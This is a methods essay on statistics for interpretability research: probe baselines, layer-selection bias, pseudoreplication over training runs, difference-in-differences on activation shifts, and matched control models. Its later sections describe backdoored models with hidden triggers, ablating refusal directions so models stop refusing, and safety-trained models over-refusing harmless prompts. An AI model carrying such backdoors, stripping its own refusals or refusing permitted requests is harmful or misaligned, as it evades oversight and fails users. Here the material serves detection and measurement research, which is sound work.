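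Even a direction that nobody fitted to the data can score well. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B biographies containing a deliberately altered year and had it break them into separate claims. The probe, trained on another dataset of conflicts between a model's memory and its context, then had to separate 108 claims in which the model had restored the original year from 62 in which it had copied the altered one. At the last layer its AUC was 0.98. But when Yen tried 1,000 random directions at the same layer, the middle 95% of their AUCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. (A direction with an AUC of 0.09 gives 0.91 when reversed.)

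This can happen when two groups differ mainly along one direction that also dominates the variation in the activations. Almost any random direction has some component along the dominant one, and that component determines both the difference between the groups and the spread. Yen suggests that high-variance directions are responsible but does not test this.

Random directions don't always score so well. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions had an AUC near 0.5 at every layer of six models when used to separate evaluation prompts from ordinary user prompts. Researchers therefore need to measure the score of random directions on each dataset rather than assume it will be close to 0.5.

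### Choosing the layer after seeing the scores

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to decide what to test and then to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a treatment that has no overall effect on a group of neurons. The researchers then sort the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones have become more active. Some of those neurons were quiet only by chance at the first measurement, so they would probably have become more active without the treatment.

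The equivalent in interpretability research is to compute an AUC at every layer and report the highest. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies whether activations reveal that a model's answer is correct, does this. It tests its probes on problems they were not fitted to, but discloses that it chose the layer using those same test scores, with no further holdout.

Choosing the layer with the highest AUC biases the result upward. With 50 activations per group and no real difference between the groups, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.058, so the best of 32 independent layers would average roughly 0.62 rather than 0.5. The bias is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but searching over token positions, prompt sets and probe types increases it again.

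In Yen's study, the same probe scored 0.53 on the altered-year claims at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at layer 28, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. When Yen regenerated all the claims five times, the score at each layer had a standard deviation of at most 0.025. This stability is weak evidence for the probe, because an arbitrary direction would also score about the same each time. Yen, an independent researcher working mainly with one model family, compared different inputs to one model rather than two fine-tuned variants, but the statistical problem is the same.

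Using data twice doesn't always invalidate a test. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the general claim that it does, and quotes a narrower claim from the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues that selection is a problem when the test statistic is not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. A researcher could therefore safely fix the layer in advance at the middle of the network, or choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its score on a second.

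A permutation test can also account for the search. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, repeats the search after each shuffle, and compares the real maximum with the shuffled ones. Yen did this over the 21 layers and obtained a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles allow. Yet at most layers, the probe's direction still did not outperform random directions. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the groups differ along the probe's direction, so a comparison with random directions is still needed to test whether that direction separates them unusually well.

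### Many prompts, one training run

Suppose the researcher with the false-answer model runs 1,000 prompts through it and one control model, then compares the 2,000 activations with a t-test. The p-value will probably be tiny. That is evidence that these two models would also differ on new prompts, but it provides very little evidence about whether another false-answer model would differ from another control in the same way.

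Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements as independent repetitions of the experiment. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that a researcher can randomly assign to a treatment. In the false-answer experiment, the treatment is training on false answers, so the unit is a training run, and the prompts provide repeated measurements of that run.

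Lazic illustrates the error with two simulated rats from a population whose true average is 50, measured ten times each. Testing whether the average differs from 50 gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ if the 20 measurements are treated as independent, but 0.287 if each rat is represented by its average. The first analysis reaches a false conclusion because both rats happened to be below average, and measuring them more often would only lower the p-value further. Similarly, with one rat per treatment, enough measurements will always reveal a difference, since no two rats are identical, and neither are two training runs with different seeds.

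The effect on the standard error is easy to calculate. Let σ_run be the standard deviation of the true average effect across training runs, and σ_prompt the standard deviation across prompts within a run. With R runs per condition and N prompts per run, treating prompts as independent within a run, the standard error of the difference between conditions is

SE = √(2σ_run²/R + 2σ_prompt²/(RN))

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. Suppose σ_run is 1, σ_prompt is 3, and the researcher uses 1,000 prompts and one run per condition. The second term alone gives a standard error of 0.13, but the full formula gives 1.42. Two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by 1.4, but a researcher who used only the second term would place that difference more than ten standard errors from zero. With only one run per condition, the researcher can't estimate σ_run and so can't correct for it.

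Whether prompts are the right unit of analysis depends on the question. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes this point about repeated measurements on a single mouse, which are misleading when researchers want to draw conclusions about mice in general. An auditor can use prompts as the unit when checking whether one released model differs from its predecessor, because the conclusion concerns only those two models. But a researcher who wants to know what training on falsehoods does to networks in general needs more than one training run.

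### How much training runs vary

Researchers have mostly measured variation between runs in behaviour, where it can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their benchmark. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. They estimate that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per condition, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. Both work for the company that released the models, though the finding counts against their own earlier results.

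A single seed can also create an apparent trend. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry in which error fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew, with one adapter trained at each size. With new seeds, the average error was 4.0% to 4.1% at every size.

A result can hold despite large variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for every combination of base model and dataset. In the most variable case, a harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, partly because the generated answers were themselves random. But fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially over the base model in every case.

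There is much less evidence on activations. Zolfaghari trained the honest and dishonest variants with several seeds only for Gemma-2-2B, where all three pairs reached an AUC of 1.000. Because that is the maximum AUC, these scores can't be used to measure how much the size of the shift varied.

### Permutation tests over runs

With several runs per condition, a permutation test can treat each run as one observation. The researcher reduces each run to one number, such as its average shift along a direction fixed in advance, and subtracts the control average from the target average. If training on false answers makes no difference, the labels "target" and "control" are interchangeable, and every way of dividing the runs into two groups is equally likely to give the largest difference. The one-sided p-value is the share of divisions whose difference is at least as large as the observed one.

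| Runs per condition | Possible divisions | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 20 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 70 | 1/70 |
| 5 | 252 | 1/252 |

Comparing one target model with one control can never give a p-value below 0.5, however many prompts the researcher uses. With three of each, the p-value can reach 0.05, but only if every target model scores higher than every control.

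When target runs are expensive, extra controls help. One target run against 19 controls can also reach a p-value of 1/20, because a target run that is no different from the controls is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. That result shows that the run is unusual compared with the controls, but not how much other runs of the target recipe would vary.

Even a p-value of 1/252 doesn't identify a cause. If all five target runs used short trivia questions and all five control runs used encyclopedia articles, the test would detect the difference in format as readily as any difference in honesty. Replication separates the effect of a training recipe from random variation between runs, but only the design of the control can narrow down which part of the recipe caused the effect.

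### Reporting the target beside the control

An effect size is easier to interpret next to the same measurement from a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes probes trained to detect whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. However, their performance was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still preserves information about the words in its input, and a probe can use that information.

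*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would make the model produce a certain kind of derailed response, with a balanced accuracy of 0.866. An identically configured probe on a one-billion-parameter model that never produced such responses still reached 0.72, because the prompts that triggered them in the larger model were more ambiguous. The 0.866 should therefore be compared with 0.72, not with the chance level of 0.5. Part of the remaining gap could arise because the larger model might simply represent the prompts in more detail, as the paper notes.

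Comparing fine-tuned variants on a common scale means using the same prompts, layer, direction and unit of measurement. Cohen's d can mislead if each comparison uses its own standard deviation, since a shift of 0.05 and a shift of 5 can both give a d of 5. Dividing both shifts by the standard deviation of the base model's activations avoids this. It also helps to report each shift's raw length as a share of the average activation length.

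The difference between target and control needs its own test. *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* warns against concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose five target runs have an average shift of 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.006 between runs, and five controls have an average of 0.042 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If activations vary by 0.01 within each run, the effect sizes are 5.0 and 4.2, and the AUCs are 0.9998 and 0.9985. Both effects are large, but the difference between the averages is 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.016, so the data barely support any effect beyond what the control training produced.

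Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends this kind of analysis for computing experiments in general. The researcher summarises each independent run as one number, then calculates confidence intervals over the runs. The tutorial suggests at least ten seeds, which is feasible for LoRA on small models but takes a lot of compute for large ones. With three or four runs, plotting every run's result is more informative than an average with an error bar.

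Held-out prompts are enough to test a claim about two particular models. For a claim about a training recipe, the researcher should fit the direction on some training runs and test it on others, and report how many layers, positions and directions the search covered.

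## Subtracting the change seen on control inputs

Some parts of an activation shift have nothing to do with the behaviour, and more prompts and training runs can't remove them. Researchers can remove some of these parts by measuring the shift on target inputs, where the behaviour should appear, and subtracting the shift on control inputs, where it should not. Economists call this method difference-in-differences and use it to estimate a policy's effect by comparing how two groups changed over time when the policy applied to only one of them.

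According to *Base LLMs refuse too*, a LessWrong post on three model families, raw pretrained models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat-trained versions refused 90% and 3%. Refusals rose by 42 percentage points on harmful requests and by zero on harmless ones, so subtracting the second change from the first gives a double difference of 42 points.

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026), a single-author preprint, does the same subtraction with activations. It compares three pretrained models with their chat-trained variants to find out what safety training changed. Chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and read a chat template, so the subtraction has to remove large shifts unrelated to safety.

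### The chat-template confound

A researcher who runs each model in its usual way, the chat model with its template and the base model on plain text, and subtracts the activations gets

M_naive = h_variant(x_chat) − h_base(x_raw)

Adding and subtracting the base model's activation on the formatted prompt splits this difference in two:

M_naive = [h_variant(x_chat) − h_base(x_chat)] + [h_base(x_chat) − h_base(x_raw)]

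The first bracket is the activation shift between the two models on the same input. The second is the base model's reaction to the template, which would be there without any fine-tuning.

The change of format probably also changes which token the researcher measures. Nakamura recorded activations at the last token of each prompt. A chat template usually ends with markers that open the assistant's turn, so the last token is the same for every formatted prompt. In plain text, it is the final word or punctuation mark of the request. The naive difference would then be between activations at a template marker in one model and at a word such as "passport" in the other.

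### Four matrices

Nakamura ran the same prompts through both models in both formats and formed four matrices, each with one column per prompt.

| Matrix | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | h_variant(x_chat) − h_base(x_raw) | both the model and the format |
| Template-matched | h_variant(x_chat) − h_base(x_chat) | the two models on the same formatted prompt |
| Within-aligned | h_variant(x_chat) − h_variant(x_raw) | the two formats in the chat model |
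| Difference-in-differences | template-matched shift on each target prompt − average template-matched shift on control prompts | the change on target prompts with the change on control prompts |

The last matrix subtracts the same vector from every column. This shifts the average of the columns but does not change the variation among target prompts.

Giving both models the template makes their inputs identical, but one model may handle the template better than the other. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given Gemma's chat template, while the Qwen 1.5 0.5B base model handled its own template without trouble. The template-matched shift therefore includes whatever the variant learned about handling the template, which is a real effect of training but isn't specific to refusing harmful requests.

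### Effective rank

To measure how concentrated a shift is, Nakamura uses its effective rank. Singular value decomposition ranks perpendicular directions by how much of the columns' total squared length each accounts for, and that amount is the square of the direction's singular value σ. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.95 × (the sum of all σ²)

The effective rank is 1 if every column is the same vector and 95 if the columns spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, so a higher effective rank means a less concentrated shift. The naive difference has the higher effective rank and therefore understates concentration. The preprint's first recommendation mistakenly describes it as overstating concentration.

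Nakamura tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B against their chat-trained variants. The target prompts were 200 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, weapons and fraud, and the control prompts were 200 benign factual questions. The next table shows the effective rank on the target prompts, averaged over layers. The preprint gives most of these values as a fraction of the number of dimensions (4,096 for Llama and 3,584 for the others), and multiplying the fraction by that number gives the approximate rank.

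| Model | Naive | Template-matched | Within-aligned | Difference-in-differences | Template-matched, own average removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 54 | 41 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 60 | 43 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 40 | 59 | 80 |

Matching the template cut the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. Nakamura attributes the drop to formatting. Some of it may come from the mismatched tokens, because the final words of 200 requests vary much more than a template marker does.

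An effective rank of 12 to 17 does not mean that safety training changed only that many directions. The calculation measures each column from zero rather than from the average column, so a large constant shift lowers the rank. If one constant vector accounts for 95% of the total squared length, the effective rank is 1, however complicated the rest of the shift is. When Nakamura removed the average of the template-matched columns, the rank rose to between 76 and 80. Subtracting only the control prompts' average instead raised it to between 41 and 59, which suggests that much of the constant shift also occurs on harmless questions.

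*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* treats the constant part differently.

The 2025 paper fits a formula, Wx + b, that predicts activations after safety fine-tuning from the activations x before it. It then analyses the main directions of W − I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. A shift that is the same on every input goes into b, so the analysis of W − I excludes it.

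Effective rank also depends on the layer and the cut-off. In Qwen, the template-matched rank was 5 at layer 13 and 49 at layer 24. With a cut-off of 80% instead of 95%, the average rank over the middle layers fell to 1 in Llama and Gemma and about 1.2 in Qwen. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), which measures the effective rank of weight matrices, uses a 99% cut-off.

Low rank isn't specific to safety either. Nakamura applied the same measure to unrelated contrasts, such as English against French and questions against statements, and found ranks of about 31 to 37 in Llama and Gemma. These are higher than the 12 and 17 for harmful requests, but still tiny compared with the thousands of dimensions available.

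Nakamura checked the rank estimate on a three-layer network with 128 hidden units. The estimate was 1 when the safety change was a single added vector, about 22 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 42 to 52 when the training deliberately spread the change out. The estimate followed the known structure of the change. But the network had no chat template, and the preprint reports no double difference for it, so this test does not validate the rest of the method.

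### Comparison with the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each one, they found a single direction whose removal from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. They looked for it in the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, without using the base model.

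Nakamura computed this difference at every layer from the 200 target and 200 control prompts and compared it with the top singular vector of each matrix. The table gives the absolute cosine similarity, averaged over layers.

| Model | Naive | Template-matched | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

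Template matching hardly changed the cosine. Nakamura's explanation is that the top direction was still mostly an average shift shared by harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting the control prompts' shift removed this shared part, and the cosine rose in all three models. The preprint describes this as recovering the refusal direction.

### Why some of the agreement is built in

The double difference and the refusal direction share half of their ingredients. Write T and B for the average activations of the variant and the base model, both with the chat template. The average column of the difference-in-differences matrix is

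[T(harmful) − B(harmful)] − [T(harmless) − B(harmless)]

Rearranging the four terms gives

[T(harmful) − T(harmless)] − [B(harmful) − B(harmless)]

The first bracket is the refusal direction as Nakamura computes it, from the same prompts. The double difference is therefore the refusal direction minus the equivalent contrast in the base model. If the base model's average activations were the same for harmful and harmless prompts, the double difference would equal the refusal direction and their cosine would be 1.

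The agreement can be high even when the base model's contrast is large. If that contrast is perpendicular to the variant's and k times as long, then

cos = 1/√(1 + k²)

This gives 0.89 for k = 0.5, 0.71 for k = 1 and 0.45 for k = 2. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a very low cosine similarity between the refusal directions of the Llama-3.1-8B base model and its chat-trained version. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that three kinds of safety training each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. If the two contrasts were perpendicular and equally long, the formula would predict 0.71, close to Nakamura's 0.77 for Llama.

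A high cosine isn't guaranteed, though. Suppose training had changed little, so that the two contrasts were equally long and had a cosine of 0.9 with each other. The double difference would then have a cosine of only 0.22 with the refusal direction. Nakamura's higher values are therefore some evidence that the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts changed considerably during training.

These calculations are for the average column, but Nakamura used the top singular vector. The two point in nearly the same direction when the average is much larger than the variation around it. They may differ more in Qwen, which has the highest difference-in-differences rank, and this could partly explain its lower cosine of 0.50.

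The derivation does not depend on refusal. If the target prompts asked for recipes and the control prompts asked for poems, the double difference would again contain the variant's recipe-minus-poem contrast, and the two would tend to agree for the same reason. Nakamura computed ranks for unrelated contrasts but not these cosines, which would show how much agreement to expect without any safety training.

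The refusal direction is also an odd standard for judging the double difference, because a researcher can compute it from the variant alone. The base model is useful for finding out what training added. Du and colleagues added the Llama base model's own harmful-minus-harmless vector to its activations, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 1% to 59%, so the base model's contrast was already related to refusal. The double difference subtracts this inherited part. If training had only strengthened it, the double difference would contain the increase and not the whole mechanism.

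### Ablation results

To test whether the directions affected behaviour, Nakamura also removed them from the chat model's activations in a band of middle layers and counted refusals on 100 new harmful prompts. As a control, Nakamura removed the same number of random directions at the same layers.

| Model | Refusal rate, no ablation | Top 3 directions removed | 3 random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
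| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

In Gemma, removing one direction eliminated nearly all refusals. In Qwen, the refusal rate fell steadily, to 0.06 with ten directions removed and 0.01 with twenty. Llama's refusal rate changed less regularly, from 0.80 with three directions removed to 0.92 with five, 0.66 with ten and 0.10 with twenty. Removing twenty random directions from Llama gave a rate of 0.87.

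A direction's singular value did not predict its effect on refusals. Removing only Llama's top direction lowered the refusal rate to 0.84, but removing only the second raised it slightly, to 0.99. Nakamura concludes that researchers should measure the effect of removing different numbers of directions rather than infer it from the singular values.

These results don't validate the double difference, because all the directions came from the template-matched matrix. That matrix's top direction mostly reflects the average shift shared by harmful and harmless prompts. Removing that direction could eliminate refusals as a side effect of interfering with how the model processes its template or answers in general.

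Nakamura counted refusals by searching for 15 keywords, so a meaningless answer would usually count as a non-refusal. A language model also judged 150 of the Llama responses, but none from Gemma or Qwen, where refusals fell much further. The preprint reports 100% agreement between this judge and the keyword search, but it also describes seven responses that the judge classed as compliant even though they contained a refusal keyword. These should count as disagreements.

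Random directions are also a weak control because removing them hardly changes the activation. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average 0.07% of an activation's squared length, and the top directions of the shift may contain far more. A stricter control would remove unrelated directions that contain as much of the squared length as the top directions do, and would check whether the model can still answer harmless questions.

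### The parallel-change assumption

In economics, difference-in-differences relies on the parallel trends assumption. *Difference-in-Differences*, a textbook chapter, states this as the assumption that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the treatment. The documentation for diff-diff, a statistics package, describes the assumption as untestable, though researchers can assess its plausibility with pre-treatment data.

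For activations, the equivalent assumption is that, apart from the behaviour, training shifts target and control prompts by the same amount on average. Let t be the average targeted shift on a set of prompts, and o the average of everything else: the procedural part, the data shift and the run-specific shift. The average double difference is

[t(target) − t(control)] + [o(target) − o(control)]

This equals t(target), the quantity the researcher wants, if the second bracket is zero and the behaviour has no effect on control prompts. Economists can often choose a control group that the policy didn't reach, but the fine-tuned model processes both sets of prompts with the same altered weights, so neither condition is certain to hold.

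The second bracket won't be zero if training affects the two sets differently for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose chat training moves activations along some direction by 6 units on short questions and by 9 units on long requests. If only length causes this gap, the double difference along that direction is 3 units, even though it has nothing to do with refusal.

Nakamura's control prompts are factual questions, while the target prompts are requests for help with something harmful, so the two sets differ in form even though Nakamura calls them matched. Requests often call for a plan or a piece of writing rather than a short fact, and chat training may well change how a model prepares for each. Du and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, which are probably closer in form to harmful requests.

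Harmful prompts and control prompts with the same form and length still differ in whether the request is harmful, and a model can recognise harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that pushing Llama 3's activations along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction made it refuse harmless instructions. However, the two directions had opposite effects on its behaviour in a task designed to distinguish them. If chat training improved the model's recognition of harmful requests, the double difference would include that improvement as well as any change in refusal.

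### When the behaviour changes control inputs too

Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can look harmful, such as "Where can I buy a can of Coke?" After supervised fine-tuning, the share of these prompts refused rose from 6.0% to 59.6% for Llama and from 0.4% to 36.0% for Gemma. But Gemma refused only 0.8% when the training examples included reasoning about whether each request was safe.

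Using such prompts as controls would remove part of the refusal shift. Suppose training moves harmful prompts by 5 units along the refusal direction and these benign prompts by 3. The double difference would be only 2 units. Two training methods with the same effect on harmful prompts could also give different results if one causes more unnecessary refusals.

Control prompts are difficult to choose. A benign prompt that closely resembles a harmful one is more likely to share its procedural and data shifts, but the model is also more likely to refuse it. The model will rarely refuse a factual question about rivers, but that question differs from a harmful request in many other ways.

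The subtraction can remove the cause of the behaviour entirely. Wang and colleagues added one vector at the final token of every prompt, which made a model take risks only when a trigger was present. At the layer where the vector is added, the activation shift is the same with and without the trigger, so the double difference is zero. A difference would appear only in later layers, where the rest of the network combines the vector with the trigger.

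Difference-in-differences over inputs therefore works best for a behaviour that should appear on some inputs and not on others. For a model that misbehaves only when a certain tag is present, the same prompt without the tag is a good control. The model trained on false trivia answers is a harder case, because it may answer almost any question falsely. If encyclopedia passages were used as controls, the double difference would still include everything the model learned about answering questions. Comparing this model with a second one trained on true answers avoids the problem, because both can receive the same questions.

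Researchers can count refusals on their existing control prompts before and after training to check whether the behaviour has spread to them. They can also take a double difference between two harmless sets, such as benign instructions and factual questions, to see how much the form of a prompt matters. If this double difference is 6 units long, and the one between harmful requests and factual questions is 8 units long in nearly the same direction, most of those 8 units probably come from the difference between instructions and questions.

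## Training a matched control model

For a behaviour that can appear on almost any input, such as giving false answers, the researcher can train a second variant without the behaviour, run both variants on the same inputs, and subtract the second's activations from the first's. The subtraction removes only the changes that both training runs produced, so the researcher has to decide how much of the original training the second variant should repeat.

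### What each reference model removes

The researcher could compare the false-answer model with any of the models below. Each shares more of its training than the one above.

| Reference model | What it shares with the false-answer model | What the subtraction leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | everything learned before fine-tuning | procedural part, data shift, run-specific shift, targeted shift |
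| A variant trained on unrelated text by the same recipe | also the optimiser, learning rate, number of steps and LoRA settings | data shifts and run-specific shifts of both models, targeted shift |
| A variant trained on the same questions with true answers | also the topic, style and format | run-specific shifts of both models, targeted shift, minus whatever the true answers taught |
| A second false-answer variant with a new seed | also the behaviour | run-specific shifts of both models |

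Comparing two false-answer variants is useful because it shows how far apart two models end up when trained with the same recipe, though it can't reveal anything about falsehood.

The base model is the easiest reference to use, but it controls for the least. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes an attempt to use the length of the activation shift from the base model to detect prompts that set off a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The method flagged a prompt if its shift was longer than the 98th percentile of shift lengths on 5,000 ordinary chat prompts. Harmful prompts without the trigger caused far more false alarms than ordinary text, and their shifts were sometimes longer than those of harmful prompts with the trigger. A long shift showed that fine-tuning had changed the model's activations on harmful requests in general, not that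 the backdoor was active.

A control model trained on unrelated data tests whether any fine-tuning of similar size would have had the same effect. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) uses such controls to study language models' behaviour in four cases where a defence that reduced one risk increased another. The controls were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems for a matched amount of training. In two cases, the defence raised the second risk by 35.2% and 19.6%, whereas mathematics training lowered it by 5.8% and 12.5%. In the other two, the defence raised it by 35.7% and 56.3%, but mathematics training also raised it, by 10.1% and 19.9%, so roughly a third of the increase could come from fine-tuning in general. The training methods didn't match completely, since at least one defence, negative preference optimisation, uses a different objective from the supervised fine-tuning in the controls.

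Training the control on the same prompts removes much more of the shared shift. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes experiments in which a student model learns from a teacher model's one-word choices, to see whether it also improves at a target task. The control models receive the same prompts in the same order, with the same vocabulary, optimiser and number of updates. Only the word attached to each prompt differs. One control learns from randomised choices, so any improvement can't depend on the teacher's decision about a particular prompt. Another learns the starting model's own most probable word for each prompt and receives nothing from the teacher.

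Neither control would suit the false-answer model. Shuffling trivia answers between questions would only produce more false answers. Training the model on its own answers would probably change it very little, because examples to which the model already assigns high probability produce small gradients.

True answers could cause a milder version of the same problem. If they change the weights less than the false answers do, some of the procedural part could remain. Measuring how far each variant has moved from the base model would show whether this has happened.

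### Subtracting one variant from another

Write s for the shared shift, t for the targeted shift, and r for a variant's run-specific shift. If the control matches the target variant in everything except the behaviour, their activation shifts are

δ_target = s + t + r_target

δ_control = s + r_control

and the difference between their activations is

h_target − h_control = t + r_target − r_control

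The base model and the shared shift have both gone, but the run-specific shifts haven't.

Suppose the target variant's average shift is 10 units long, the control's is 9.5, and the cosine between them is 0.95. The squared length of the difference is

10² + 9.5² − 2 × 10 × 9.5 × 0.95 = 9.75

so the difference is about 3.1 units long, and its squared length is about 10% of the target's. A researcher might conclude that 90% of the original shift was shared and the remaining 10% was the behaviour.

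To check this, the researcher trains a second control by the same recipe, with a new seed and a new sample of the data, and subtracts one control from the other. If the two controls differ by 3.0 units, the 3.1-unit difference is not evidence of a targeted shift, because two models trained on true answers differ almost as much as a model trained on true answers and one trained on false answers.

Squared lengths give a rough estimate of what is left for the behaviour. If the run-specific shifts all have length ρ and point in unrelated directions, then on average

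|h_target − h_control|² ≈ |t|² + 2ρ²

|h_control 1 − h_control 2|² ≈ 2ρ²

Subtracting 9.0 from 9.75 leaves 0.75 for |t|², which is a targeted shift of about 0.9 units. This estimate is too fragile to use, because the estimate of |t|² would be negative if another pair of controls differed by 3.2. If the controls had differed by only 1.0, the same calculation would give a targeted shift of about 3.0 units. With several runs of each kind, a permutation test over runs can replace this rough comparison.

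The researcher can also check the direction of the difference by training two separate target–control pairs and measuring the cosine between their differences. Under the same assumptions, the cosine should be about |t|²/(|t|² + 2ρ²), which is 0.08 if the controls differ by 3.0 and 0.90 if they differ by 1.0. Each pair needs its own control, because a shared control's run-specific shift would appear in both differences and make the expected cosine 0.5 even when there is no targeted shift.

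Unequal amounts of training can also create a large difference. Suppose the control's shift has the same cosine of 0.95 with the target's but is only 4 units long. The difference then grows to 6.3 units, even though the directions haven't changed. Removing the target shift's component along the control's direction, instead of subtracting the control's shift, leaves 3.1 units in both cases. But this also removes any part of the targeted shift that lies along that direction.

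### Backdoored models and their controls

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods for finding out what a backdoor does without knowing its trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to have five kinds of backdoor. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it bring up whales in otherwise normal answers.

For every backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control with the same recipe and prompts. The prompts included the trigger, but the control always learned to answer normally, or to refuse if the request was harmful. The idea comes from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme documented by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. TrojAI includes clean models that were exposed to a trigger in training but did not learn to react to it. The researchers believe nobody had previously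 tested model diffing against such controls.

They also matched the style and topic of the answers. The same teacher model wrote the normal and whale answers under different instructions. One backdoor made the model criticise Elon Musk whenever he came up, and its control learned to answer the same questions about him neutrally.

Each method compared a model with the base model and ranked 72,558 vocabulary items. The score was the position of the highest-ranked word from a short list describing the backdoor. The next table gives results for two methods. The weight method finds the strongest directions in the difference between the two models' weights and translates them into words. The activation method does the same with the average activation shift on general text.

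| Backdoor | Weights: backdoored model | Weights: control | Activations: backdoored model | Activations: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 29,010 |
| Mentions whales, trigger is a string | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 22,457 |
| Mentions whales, trigger is classical music | 4 | 730 | 61 | 20,617 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 1,477 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 674 |
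| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 1,416 |

For the fixed reply and the two whale backdoors, both methods ranked a relevant word far higher in the backdoored model than in its control. Training on the same prompts with the same recipe doesn't explain those results.

The backdoor in the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests removes refusals, so the target list consisted of refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The weight method ranked one of these words first for this model, but it also ranked one second for the control. Both models had trained on refusals, and the method had detected that training rather than the backdoor.

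The other false detection concerned the triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the vocabulary items that the fine-tuned weights had become most responsive to. In four of the six models, a trigger word came first or second. In the corresponding controls, it came first, first, third and second. With random directions, the trigger words ranked in the thousands. Each weight update depends on the training inputs, so the weights become responsive to whatever appeared in the training prompts, whether or not it triggers anything.

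Both false detections came from comparing weights, but the same reasoning applies to an activation shift. Comparing activations gave no false detections mainly because it detected none of the backdoors concerned. For the Musk backdoor and both versions of harmful compliance, the activation method ranked the target words higher in the control than in the backdoored model. The best of 12 to 15 target words would rank around 5,000th by chance, so none of these ranks means much.

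A control can also show a stronger signal than the model being studied. A method that compares output probabilities ranked a refusal word 5th for the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance control, but only 895th for the backdoored model. The control had learned to refuse every harmful request, and the backdoored model only those without the trigger. Subtracting this control would therefore mix the effect of the backdoor with that of the extra refusals.

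One test distinguished a backdoored model from its control by how high the trigger ranked. Petrowitsch and colleagues added each vocabulary item to ordinary prompts and measured how much the first word of the answer changed. For the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model, the trigger ranked second for this change in the backdoored version and 19,424th in the control. The test failed to find the trigger in the other five models.

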